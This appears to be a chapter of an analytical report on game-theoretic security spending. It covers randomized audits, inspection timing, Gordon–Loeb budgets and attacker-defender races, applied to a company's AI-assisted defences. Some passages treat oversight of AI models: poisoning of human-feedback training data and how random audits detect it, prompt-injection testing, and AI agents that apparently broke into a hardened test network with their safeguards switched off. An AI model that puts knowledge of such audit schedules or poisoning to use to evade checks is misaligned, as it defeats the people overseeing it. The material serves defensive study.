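The assumption that each part has its own separate payoff fits an AI-assisted defence less well. An attack on the triage model is worth more to the attacker if he has already blinded log collection, and a list of separate payoffs can't express that. The three rule sets do fit the assumption, because they cover different machines and he can alter only one set a day.

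### Raising coverage until the attacker is indifferent

When covering a target always hurts the attacker and helps the defender, the best probabilities come from an algorithm that Kiekintveld and colleagues call ORIGAMI. It works as follows:

1. List the targets in order of what the attacker would gain if they were uncovered, and set all coverage to zero.
2. Raise coverage on the top target until the attacker's expected payoff there falls to that of the next target on the list.
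3. Put both targets in a group and raise their coverage together, keeping their payoffs equal, until they fall to the level of the third. Continue down the list in the same way.
4. If the remaining budget can't bring the group down to the next target's level, divide what is left within the group in proportion to $1/(U_i - C_i)$. All the payoffs in the group then fall by the same amount.
5. Stop early if any target reaches a coverage of 1. The attacker still gets $C_i$ there, so pushing the other targets below that level would achieve nothing.

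At every stage, a target in the group with a common payoff of $v$ has the coverage

$$p_i = \frac{U_i - v}{U_i - C_i}.$$

In the audit example, $U_i$ is 10, 6 or 2, and we first assume that the attacker gets nothing if an audit catches him, so $C_i = 0$. We cover the payment rules first because they offer him the highest payoff. A coverage of 0.4 lowers that payoff from 10 to 6, the same as for the laptop rules, and leaves 0.6 of an audit a day.

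Bringing both down to 2, where the test-machine rules would join them, would take coverage of 0.8 and 0.667. That is more than one audit, so the budget runs out first. It does so when

$$\left(1 - \frac{v}{10}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{v}{6}\right) = 1,$$

which gives $v = 3.75$. The company should therefore audit the payment rules with probability 0.625, the laptop rules with probability 0.375 and the test-machine rules never. In practice it can draw a random number between 0 and 1 each morning and audit the payment rules if the number is below 0.625.

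| Schedule | Payment rules | Laptop rules | Test-machine rules | Attacker's best target | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | Payment rules | 6.67 |
| Always the payment rules | 1 | 0 | 0 | Laptop rules | 6 |
| In proportion to value | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 | Payment rules | 4.44 |
| Optimal | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | Payment or laptop rules | 3.75 |

No other odds can bring the loss below 3.75, because doing so would require auditing the payment rules more than 62.5% of the time and the laptop rules more than 37.5% of the time, which adds up to more than one audit a day.

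Leaving the test-machine rules out is safe, even though the attacker knows, as with a predictable schedule, that nobody will check them. He can gain only 2 there, and he expects 3.75 from either of the others. Auditing in proportion to value wastes 11% of the audits on a target he doesn't want. This holds only while the values stay the same, so if the company moves something important onto a test machine, it has to recalculate.

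*Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) gives a quick test for whether any target should go without coverage. The test starts with the common payoff the attacker would get if every target were in the covered group. If this is more than the attacker could get from the least valuable target when it is uncovered, at least one target gets no coverage. Here the common payoff would be 2/(1/10 + 1/6 + 1/2) = 2.61, which is more than the 2 available from the least valuable target.

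With two audits a day, the test-machine rules join the group. Coverage becomes 0.870 for the payment rules, 0.783 for the laptop rules and 0.348 for the test-machine rules, and the loss falls to 1.30. The company then needs to choose a pair of rules at random each day. It audits the payment and laptop rules together 65.2% of the time, the payment and test-machine rules 21.7% of the time, and the laptop and test-machine rules 13.0% of the time. If every analyst can audit every target, the company can turn any set of coverage probabilities into a lottery like this. If only one analyst understands the laptop rules, it can't achieve some sets of probabilities.

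An attacker who is caught usually loses something, such as his access to the update channel. Suppose he loses the equivalent of 2, so that $C_i = -2$. The algorithm now gives coverage of 0.6 for the payment rules and 0.4 for the laptop rules, and he expects 2.8 from either. The company loses 4 if he chooses the payment rules and 3.6 if he chooses the laptop rules. The usual convention is to assume he chooses the laptop rules, and the company can make him prefer them by auditing them very slightly less. But if he doesn't mind being caught after all, he will choose the payment rules, and the company would have done better with its original odds, which held the loss to 3.75 whether or not he minded being caught.

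The game also lasts for only one attack. Iqbal and colleagues studied a longer game, in which a successful attack destroys its target, and found that protecting a target can then attract attacks. Suppose an attacker gains 3 by destroying an unprotected target and 1 from a failed attack on a protected one. If the target survives, it is worth another 4 to him later, so attacking the protected target earns him 5 and attacking the unprotected one earns him only 3. In one of their cases, the defender does best to stop protecting a target and leave part of the budget unspent. Something similar could happen in the company's SOC if successful tampering led the company to scrap a rule set that the attacker had hoped to exploit again.

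### Airports, flights and ports

Security forces have used these games for nearly two decades. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes two of the systems. The police at Los Angeles International Airport have used ARMOR since August 2007 to randomise the checkpoints on roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals. The US Federal Air Marshal Service began a limited pilot of IRIS in October 2009 to randomise which international flights carry armed air marshals.

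Jain and colleagues give several reasons for letting software draw up the schedule. People fall into patterns when they try to choose at random. A uniform schedule puts effort into targets that few attackers want, and one weighted by value still doesn't account for how an attacker would respond, as the audit example shows. A schedule based on past attacks adjusts only after attackers have changed targets.

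Assigning air marshals to flights was much harder than scheduling the checkpoints. The Los Angeles problem had roughly 800 possible assignments of dog teams to terminals, while US airlines flew about 27,000 domestic and more than 2,000 international flights a day. Each marshal's next flight also had to leave from the city where the last one landed.

By January 2009, police at ARMOR's checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles. This shows that a working police force could follow a randomised schedule for over a year, but not whether the schedule deterred anyone. There is no record of attackers who stayed away, and attacks on airports are so rare that several years without one would prove little. A mathematical comparison with a uniform schedule shows which schedule is better only if the attacker behaves as the model assumes.

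The US Coast Guard plans its patrols with a later system, which assumes that the attacker chooses better targets more often than worse ones, rather than always finding his best response. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million, citing two benefit-cost studies from 2020. Milind Tambe, a co-author, helped to build the Los Angeles and air marshal systems, and saving money doesn't necessarily mean preventing attacks.

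Computer security was an early candidate for the same approach. Vaněk, Yin and colleagues modelled a network in which an attacker sends malicious packets from several entry points and the defender can inspect only some of the traffic without slowing it too much. The company's position is more like this network's than an airport's, although the parts of an AI-assisted defence are harder to value than terminals or computers.

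### A proposal for overseeing AI models

Kim, Choo and colleagues propose applying security games to the oversight of AI models. They discuss three places where people have too little time to check everything, but they report no experiments.

The first is feedback data, the human judgements of which answer is better that developers partly rely on to train models. A dishonest contributor can corrupt some of these judgements, and Kim, Choo and colleagues cite research in which poisoning 1% to 5% of such data was enough to shift a model's outputs. In their game, the defender commits to a random audit policy and the attacker decides which judgements to corrupt. They assume the attacker knows the whole policy. They accept that this will rarely be true, but treat it as a cautious assumption because he may notice which contributors get checked. The company could also randomly audit the corrections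 its analysts make to the triage model's verdicts, if it later trains the model on them.

The second is testing before release, where the targets are fields such as coding, medicine and law, and the inspectors are human experts and weaker AI models. Errors in coding may be more common, but errors in medicine can do more harm. Solving the game gives the amount of review for each field, and the reviewers then try to break the model by the usual methods.

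The third is deciding which model should do which task. Stronger models cost more, so a company can't use them everywhere, and an attacker will look for the tasks left to weaker ones. Here the tasks are the targets, and assigning a strong model to a task counts as covering it.

The obstacles that they name mostly concern the inputs to the game:

- To set payoffs for feedback data, the defender has to estimate how much each corrupted judgement would change the model, even when the data are noisy and changing and contributors may be colluding.
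- Reviewing should reflect rare disasters more than average error, and it is hard to put numbers on those.
- Human experts, weaker models and automated tests miss different things, and no common framework describes them all as inspectors.
- Many tasks consist of several steps, so they don't divide neatly into targets.
- Records of past attacks are too few to show reliably how attackers choose.
- Nobody knows in advance how often each model will fail at each task. The defender has to learn this while already using the models, and the payoffs may shift meanwhile.

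They also ask what the method could guarantee against attackers weaker than the all-seeing one it assumes.

A weaker inspector would change the company's schedule considerably. If a cheap model does the daily audit and catches only half of the tampering in the rules it checks, the best probabilities of auditing become 0.875 for the payment rules and 0.125 for the laptop rules, and the loss rises from 3.75 to 5.63. Always auditing the payment rules would give a loss of 6, so randomising now saves very little. When audits are poor, the company has to concentrate them on the most valuable target just to make it no more attractive to the attacker than the next.

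### Inspections at random times

The time of an inspection can be random as well as its place. In Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, an intruder is already somewhere on an attack graph and moves towards a target while the defender is away. The defender comes back at random moments. If the intruder takes $r_a$ steps per unit of time on average and the defender makes $r_d$ inspections, the next event is always a step with probability $r_a/(r_a + r_d)$, however long it has been since the last inspection. His chance of completing $n$ steps before the next inspection is therefore

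$$\left(\frac{r_a}{r_a + r_d}\right)^n.$$

Kouam and Rass use two steps for each inspection, which gives (2/3)ⁿ. The table compares this with a case they don't consider, in which inspections come at regular intervals, at the same average rate, and the intruder starts just after an inspection.

| Steps to the target | Chance with random times | Chance with regular times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 59% |
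| 3 | 30% | 32% |
| 4 | 20% | 14% |
| 5 | 13% | 5% |

Random timing works better against short attacks, because the intruder can no longer choose a start time that guarantees a full interval before the next inspection, but worse against long ones, because some gaps will by chance be long enough to complete the attack. If hijacking the triage model puts an attacker two steps from the payment servers, random inspections are the better choice for that route. For a five-step route, the company would do better to inspect regularly, or to randomise within limits so that no gap becomes very long.

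In this model the defender randomises only the timing of inspections, not the choice of which nodes to protect, because Kouam and Rass think companies find randomised plans difficult to carry out. One of their examples suggests that fixing the choice could weaken the defence considerably. An intruder can reach a target through node B or node C, with an 80% chance of having enough time on either route, or take a longer route with a 35% chance. The defender can protect one node. If the intruder sees which node is protected, he takes the other short route and succeeds 80% of the time. If the defender instead tossed a coin between B and C each time, and the intruder knew only the odds, his chance on either short route would fall to 40%, which is still better than his chance on the longer one.

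The choice of fixed nodes still strongly affects how often the intruder succeeds. Kouam and Rass tested their method on attack graphs drawn from real security assessments and compared it with the common shortcut of protecting nodes on the shortest route. On the graph for Unguard, a web application with deliberate flaws, the intruder succeeded 9% of the time with the best five nodes protected and 27.5% with five nodes selected using the shortcut. On the graph for a warehouse robot, the MiR100, the figures were 2.5% and 16.7%.

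The robot's graph has a bottleneck, so the best nodes were the same whether or not the intruder could see them, and with only one node to protect, the shortcut found the right one. Unguard's graph has 33 nodes and four largely separate lines of attack. Blocking the shortest route there only diverts the intruder, so the method searches for nodes that several lines share, such as a database that two of them pass through. Both results assume that a protected node detects every intruder and that the defender learns nothing from one inspection that could guide the next. The first assumption favours the defender, while the second leaves out information that a real SOC would have.

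### Guiding an AI agent with computed equilibria

A company can also move red-team time, and AI agents now do some of that work. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, gave such an agent advice from an inspection game. A language model reads the agent's logs and draws an attack graph. A program then calculates the equilibrium, meaning the probabilities with which a defender should inspect each node and an attacker should take each route. In one example, the defender divides inspections 67% to 33% between two nodes and ignores two others. A short summary goes into the agent's instructions and is updated after about every 80 tool calls.

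They tested the summaries on a practice machine with a well-known flaw called Shellshock, giving the agent up to 40 minutes per attempt.

| Advice to the agent | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| Summary from a fixed template | 15 | 3 | 20.0% |
| Summary written by a language model | 14 | 6 | 42.9% |

The success rate was 13.3% (2 of 15 attempts) without advice, 20.0% with one kind of summary and 42.9% (6 of 14) with the other. According to the abstract, adding the summary raised success from 20.0% to 42.9%, but those figures compare the two kinds of summary. Even the larger gap, between 13.3% and 42.9%, is weak evidence because there were so few attempts. If the advice made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still occur about 11% of the time.

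They then ran contests between teams of one attacking agent and one defending agent. The table shows the results of guided teams against an unguided one, and the remaining matches were ties.

| Which agents had advice | First contest: won / lost | Second contest: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33.3% / 42.9% | 19.0% / 23.8% |
| Defender only | 57.1% / 28.6% | 25.0% / 15.0% |
| Both, with separate graphs | 52.9% / 23.5% | 13.6% / 31.8% |
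| Both, sharing one graph | 38.1% / 33.3% | 52.4% / 28.6% |

In both contests, advice helped a team when only its defender received it, but not when only its attacker did. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suspect that the advised attacker kept pursuing routes that had stopped working. They conclude that sharing one graph is best, but in the first contest the team that shared a graph did worse against the unadvised team than a team with only its defender advised.

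These are small tests by the agent's own developers, on challenges they rate "very easy". The paper reports 25 matches for each pairing, but 57.1% can't be a share of 25 matches (it fits 12 out of 21), so the actual number of matches may be smaller. A company could reasonably try the method to direct its own red-team agents, since a poor suggestion would waste only some testing time. It would need much better evidence before using such advice to choose which parts to leave uninspected.

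## How much to spend, and whether to prevent compromise or repair it faster

So far the company has worked with a fixed budget. It also has to decide how large that budget should be, and how to split it between preventing compromises and ending them sooner.

### The Gordon–Loeb rule

Most work on the size of security budgets starts from Gordon and Loeb (2002), *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model, a breach would cost a firm $L$. It happens with probability $v$ if the firm spends nothing more on security, and spending $z$ lowers that probability. In the simplest version of one of their two breach functions, the probability becomes

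$$S(z,v) = \frac{v}{\alpha z + 1},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much each dollar achieves. Spending $1/\alpha$ halves the probability.

The firm wants to minimise its spending plus its remaining expected loss, $z + S(z,v)L$. It should stop when one more dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss:

$$\frac{\alpha v L}{(\alpha z+1)^2} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z^* = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha v L}-1}{\alpha}.$$

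Suppose an attack on the company's update channel has a 50% chance of success and would cost the company $1 million if it succeeded, and that the first $100,000 of hardening would halve that chance. Then $v = 0.5$, $L = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.00001$, so $\alpha vL = 5$. The company should spend about $123,600, or 25% of the expected loss of $500,000. The chance of a breach falls to 22%, and the total expected cost, including the hardening, falls from $500,000 to about $347,000. If $\alpha vL$ were 1 or less, the first dollar of hardening would save no more than a dollar, and the company should spend nothing.

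Their other breach function is $v^{\alpha z+1}$. With the same figures, the best amount to spend is about $179,000, or 36% of the expected loss. But if $v$ is 0.99, the best amount is zero, because hardening barely improves a part that is almost certain to be breached. A company that always spends most on its most vulnerable part could therefore be wasting money.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both functions, the best amount to spend never exceeds $1/e$ (about 37%) of the expected loss. For the simple version above, the limit is 25%, which it reaches when $\alpha vL = 4$.

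Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, credit Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge with independently extending the rule to all log-convex breach functions. In a log-convex function, each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining breach probability than the dollar before it.

The proof is short. Let $s$ be the breach probability at the best level of spending. The last dollar saves one dollar, so it lowers the probability by $1/L$, which is a fraction $1/(sL)$ of what remains. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so $\ln(v/s) \ge z^*/(sL)$. Rearranging gives

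$$z^* \le vL \cdot \frac{s}{v}\ln\frac{v}{s} \le \frac{vL}{e},$$

because $x\ln(1/x)$ is never more than $1/e$.

The 37% limit fails for other functions. Kjell Hausken found cases that break it when spending brings increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. Jan Willemson, in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), constructed a function that meets Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but calls for spending 50% of the expected loss. With slightly weaker conditions, he got close to 100%.

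Increasing returns are common when parts are worth hardening only together, like the company's two response agents. If hardening both agents costs $400,000 and removes an expected loss of $500,000, the company should do it, even though the cost is 80% of the expected loss. The 37% limit applies to steadily diminishing returns, so the company shouldn't treat it as a cap on its whole budget.

### When the attacker reacts to spending

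Gordon and Loeb's breach probability depends only on what the firm spends. An attacker who sees the hardening may try more often, or give up. Ebel and Mitra add this reaction by letting $s$ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attacker pays $c$ for each attempt and gains $G$ if any of them works. If he makes $y$ independent attempts, his expected profit is

$$G\left[1-(1-s)^y\right] - cy.$$

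The attacker makes no attempts if $s \le 1 - e^{-c/G}$, which is close to $c/G$ when the cost of an attempt, $c$, is small compared with the prize, $G$. Ebel and Mitra call the spending that lowers $s$ to this level the price of deterrence.

The table shows one of their examples, with money in units of $100,000. A breach costs the company 10 and earns the attacker 10. Each attempt costs the attacker 1 and succeeds 75% of the time before any hardening. The first unit of spending halves that rate. The model allows fractions of an attempt.

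| Company spends | Chance per attempt | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 9.28 |
| 1.74 | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | 8.61 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 2.2 | 25% | 7.51 |
| 6.88 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | 6.88 |

A company that followed Gordon and Loeb would spend 1.74 and expect a 27% chance of a breach. But the attacker responds by nearly doubling his attempts, so the actual chance is 69%. The best choice is to spend the full amount needed to deter him, which is 92% of the expected loss that Gordon and Loeb would calculate (0.75 × 10 = 7.5).

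As the defender spends more, the attacker first makes more attempts and then fewer, which Ebel and Mitra compare to an arms race that one side eventually abandons. They prove that the defender's best choice is always to deter the attacker completely, spend an intermediate amount, or spend nothing. A small change in circumstances can make the best choice jump from one of these to another.

For example, suppose the cost of an attempt halves to 0.5. The cost of deterrence rises to 14.38, which is more than the breach would cost. Spending 1.74 now leads to a total cost of 10.18, because the attacker offsets most of the hardening by trying again. The company does best to spend nothing on this kind of prevention and accept an expected cost of 9.64, whereas it did best to spend heavily when attempts cost more.

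The model assumes that the attacker knows $s$, learns nothing from failed attempts, and is not detected because of them. It also treats the loss as a lump sum, so a company that recovers in an hour loses as much as one that takes a month. To compare prevention with repair, the company needs a model in which the loss depends on how long recovery takes.

### The race to find a flaw

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a race between an attacker and a defender to find the same flaw in an AI system. If the defender finds it first, nothing happens. If the attacker does, he controls the system until the defender repairs it. Some of their symbols are the same as Gordon and Loeb's but have different meanings:

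- $m$ is the defender's discovery rate, so the defender takes an average time of $1/m$ to find and fix the flaw before anyone exploits it.
- $\mu$ is the repair rate after a compromise, which lasts an average time of $1/\mu$.
- $a$ is the attacker's search effort, and $r$ is his discovery rate per unit of effort.
- $v$ is now what the attacker gains per unit of time while the compromise lasts, not a probability.
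- $c$ is his cost per unit of effort, which he pays in advance.
- $L$ is now the defender's loss per unit of time, not per breach.

For the company, red-team exercises and automated tests for prompt injection raise $m$. Practised procedures for revoking tokens and restoring an earlier version of a model raise $\mu$. Log collection and the triage model also affect $\mu$, because the company has to notice a compromise before it can repair it. The SolarWinds attackers, for example, went unnoticed for months. An attacker who makes the triage model miss alerts slows the repair of every other part he compromises.

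The defender chooses $m$ and $\mu$, and the attacker sees them before choosing $a$. Both sides take random times to find the flaw, and the attacker wins the race with probability $ra/(ra+m)$. His expected profit is therefore

$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m} - ca.$$

He should add effort until another unit brings in only as much as it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives $ra + m = \sqrt{vrm/(c\mu)}$, so his best response is

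$$a^* = \frac{1}{r}\left(\sqrt{\frac{vrm}{c\mu}} - m\right),$$

or zero if this is negative. It reaches zero when

$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c}.$$

The attacker stays away if the discovery rate times the repair rate reaches $D = vr/c$. A company that doubles its repair rate therefore needs only half the discovery rate to deter him. Faster repair deters him because a shorter compromise earns him less.

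If $m\mu$ is below $D$, the attacker succeeds with probability $1 - \sqrt{m\mu/D}$. The average time spent compromised is this probability divided by $\mu$, counting races the defender wins as zero. Faster repair lowers both the probability and $1/\mu$. Faster discovery lowers only the probability, and it can make an active attacker search harder for a while, much as in Ebel and Mitra's arms race.

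In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, $m$, $\mu$, $r$ and $c$ are all 1, $v$ is 4 and $L$ is 8. The product $m\mu$ is 1, which is below the threshold $D$ of 4, so the attacker searches. The attacker succeeds half the time, so the expected loss is 8 × 0.5 = 4. They chose these values to illustrate the model and did not fit them to data on real attacks.

The result depends on losses building up over time. If a hijacked endpoint-response agent isolates the payment servers, every hour of outage costs the company money, so faster repair helps. But if an attacker uses stolen tokens to copy customer records in the first ten minutes, a repair on the second day saves very little. For such losses, prevention matters much more than it does in the model.

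### The cheapest way to deter, and when to stop short of it

Let $\kappa$ be the price of raising the discovery rate by one unit and $\eta$ the price of raising the repair rate by one unit. The company already has rates $m_0$ and $\mu_0$. If it wants to deter the attacker, it should buy just enough to make $m\mu = D$. Substituting $\mu = D/m$ and minimising $\kappa m + \eta D/m$ gives

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\eta D}{\kappa}}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa D}{\eta}}.$$

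At this point $\kappa m = \eta\mu$, so the two capabilities, including what the company already had, are worth the same at current prices. The extra cost is $2\sqrt{\kappa\eta D} - \kappa m_0 - \eta\mu_0$. If either formula gives a rate below the company's current one, the company should raise only the other capability.

Deterrence may cost more than it saves. In the main example, suppose discovery costs 1.5 per unit and repair costs 2. The table compares the best plan of each kind.

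| Plan | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of compromise | Average time compromised | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Discovery only | 1.78 | 1 | 33% | 0.33 | 3.83 |
| Repair only | 1 | 1.65 | 36% | 0.22 | 3.03 |
| Some of both | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 0.20 | 3.03 |
| Full deterrence | 2.31 | 1.73 | 0% | 0 | 3.43 |

Under the best plan, the defender buys some discovery and some repair and lets the attack continue, but this beats buying only repair by less than 0.01. Discovery lowers the chance of compromise slightly more than repair does, but repair saves far more money, even though its price per unit is higher.

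Majumdar and Chavan work out which plan is best at any pair of prices. Write $q = \sqrt{m_0\mu_0/D}$ for how close the company already is to deterrence, where 1 is enough. If $q$ is below 1, the rules are:

- Buy nothing if discovery costs at least $Lq/(2m_0\mu_0)$ per unit and repair costs at least $(L/\mu_0^2)(1-q/2)$. In the example, these prices are 2 and 6.
- Deter the attacker if discovery costs no more than $L/(2D)$ or repair costs no more than $Lm_0^2/(2D^2)$. In the example, these prices are 1 and 0.25.
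- Otherwise, buy one capability or both, but not enough to deter.

If repair costs 2, for example, the company should deter the attacker when discovery costs 1 or less, buy some of both when discovery costs between 1 and about 1.56, and buy only repair when discovery costs more. While the company is buying both, a further fall in the price of repair leads it to buy more repair and less discovery. Each compromise then ends sooner, but the chance of compromise stays the same.

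The cost of finding attacks depends partly on how many attacks each fix stops. Majumdar and Chavan also consider a system with many flaws, in which testers find one attack at random each round. If 1,000 attacks work at the start and each fix stops only the attack that prompted it, the testers need about 7,500 rounds on average to stop them all. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each fix stops a whole family, they need about 29 rounds. A company that blocks one malicious log entry at a time therefore spends far more on finding attacks than one that fixes the underlying weakness.

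This also requires each fix to keep working. Later training can weaken a model's earlier protection, so Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping a growing collection of known attacks that every new version must still block, and harmless cases that it must let through. New tools and longer inputs can keep adding attacks, so a defender may eventually fix each one but always have others left to fix.

### What cheaper attacks do to the threshold

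The threshold $D = vr/c$ is inversely proportional to the attacker's cost $c$. If that cost halves, the company needs twice the discovery rate to deter him, or twice the repair rate, or about 41% more of each. The highest price of discovery at which deterrence is worthwhile, $L/(2D)$, also halves.

Majumdar and Chavan varied the attacker's cost while holding discovery at 0.6 per unit and repair at 1.2. They compared a defender who can buy both with one who can buy only discovery.

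| Attacker's cost | Threshold $D$ | Best discovery rate | Best repair rate | Chance of compromise | Total cost, both available | Total cost, discovery only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0% | 1.59 | 1.80 |
| 0.6 | 6.7 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 0% | 2.58 | 3.40 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 1.21 | 2.30 | 58% | 3.71 | 5.73 |
| 0.125 | 32 | 1 | 2.40 | 73% | 4.10 | 6.57 |

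As attacks get cheaper, the company first buys more discovery and more repair. Once an attack costs less than 0.6, it should stop trying to deter the attacker, and its best discovery rate falls sharply. When an attack costs 0.125, it should put all its new money into repair, which gives it a total cost of 4.10. A company that can buy only discovery would have a total cost of 6.57, barely less than the 6.59 it would face if it bought nothing.

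The newest evidence on attack costs comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models started with network access but no account, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI had strengthened the network's security and had not planted a route for the models to find.

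According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run cost about $50 and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

These figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that controlling the company's network is worth $1,000 an hour to an attacker. Treat one run as one unit of effort and the medians as averages. We can then write the deterrence condition in terms of average times:

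$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{\mu} \le \frac{c}{vr}.$$

For GPT-6 Astra, the right-hand side is 429 × 42.6 / 1,000 ≈ 18.3, so the company could deter the attacker if it took an average of about 4.3 hours to find the flaw and 4.3 hours to repair a compromise. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 168 × 15.4 / 1,000 ≈ 2.6, so finding and repairing could each take about 1.6 hours. With the newer model, if repairs took a day, the company would have to find the flaw in about six minutes. The product of the two times has to be about seven times smaller for the newer model because it is cheaper and faster.

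The real requirement is probably less severe. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and a misconfigured router let them reach internal services more easily than AISI had intended. The network had automated endpoint protection but no security operations centre, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. A defender who detects and stops an attempt raises the attacker's cost per success, but the test did not measure by how much. However, AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026) and expects that better supporting software or larger budgets could improve them.

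It is also hard to predict how quickly costs will keep falling. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with an earlier estimate of 8 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted, but it wasn't clear whether they marked a new trend. The 4.7-month estimate is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time within a limit of 2.5 million tokens (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). It measures how difficult a task models can complete within that limit, not how much an attack costs, so the company can't put it directly into $D$.

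The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December test with advice that fits the model fairly well. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", detect suspicious activity quickly, and be able to isolate and recover compromised systems while keeping critical services running. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes his warning that the test is not evidence that an AI model could evade a capable security operations team.

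This makes repair the safer use of the company's next dollar wherever losses build up by the hour, because repair keeps its value even if the company can't deter attackers. The company should also keep paying for its current discovery work, because the model's last row holds discovery at its existing rate. The model also assumes that the defender knows when to start a repair, whereas real alarms are often wrong.

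### Spending that grows with the AI deployed

A company that answers cheaper attacks by deploying more AI also gives attackers more to aim at. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on securing it. Let $A$ be the amount of AI deployed, $d$ the security spending, $\theta$ the AI's capability, and $\lambda$ how severe breaches are in that firm's line of work. (Choi writes $\alpha$ for the amount deployed.) A breach happens with probability $A/(A+d)$ and causes damage of $\lambda\theta A$. The firm's best spending satisfies

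$$\frac{\lambda\theta A^2}{(A+d)^2} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d}{A} = \sqrt{\lambda\theta} - 1.$$

If $\lambda\theta$ is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing. Otherwise, the spending needed for each unit of AI rises with capability. At $\lambda = 2$ and $\theta = 2$, the firm spends 1 per unit, and if capability quadruples to 8, it spends 3.

Greater capability also makes the AI more productive, but a firm that faces severe breaches may still respond to better AI by deploying less of it. Choi calls this the deployment paradox, which occurs when $\lambda$ is above 1 and $\theta$ is still below $\lambda$. The table shows Choi's results for four industries at $\theta = 2$. Without cyber risk, each would deploy 4 units.

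| Industry | Breach severity $\lambda$ | AI deployed | Security spending per unit | Total security spending | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 2.62 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 84% |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 1.98 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 66% |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.84 | 0.58 | 1.07 | 63% |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

Healthcare needs the most security per unit but spends slightly less in total than financial services, because it deploys much less AI. The percentages refer only to the added risk from AI and are not forecasts. Choi set $\lambda$ by dividing each industry's average breach cost in 2024 by the overall average of $4.88 million, and picked the other values for illustration.

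The growth in spending depends on the assumption that firms give more capable AI more authority, such as wider access to data or permission to act alone. Choi treats this as a condition for applying the model, not as an established fact. Surveys offer some support. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed, and only 22% applied access controls consistently. But the surveys do not show that authority rises with capability, and Choi notes that no existing dataset records both.

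If the firm instead keeps an agent's permissions fixed as the model behind it improves, the damage no longer depends on capability. In the same units, the required spending becomes $\sqrt{\lambda} - 1$ per unit of AI. For healthcare, that is 0.41 instead of 1.00, and the best deployment rises from 1.00 to 2.17. The paradox also disappears. So when the company upgrades the model in its endpoint-response agent, it can avoid much of the extra security cost by keeping the same list of machines the agent may isolate.

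The breach probability is also an assumption. It is Gordon and Loeb's simple function with $v = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/A$, so the same limit applies, and optimal spending never exceeds 25% of the damage an undefended breach would cause. It also implies that a firm can keep the chance of a breach constant by raising security spending in proportion to deployment. Choi also tries a version in which the opportunities for attack grow faster than deployment, as they might if each new agent can be reached through several others. The chance of a breach then rises with deployment even when the firm spends optimally.

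The exact amount to spend per unit of deployed AI depends on how the model measures defence. The model assumes that one unit of spending costs the firm one unit of profit and offsets one unit of deployed AI. If spending were four times as effective, healthcare would need to spend 0.75 per unit of deployed AI instead of 1. If it were a quarter as effective, healthcare would spend nothing, because security would no longer be worth buying. A company can't use $\sqrt{\lambda\theta} - 1$ as a budget until it has measured how much its own spending reduces breaches.

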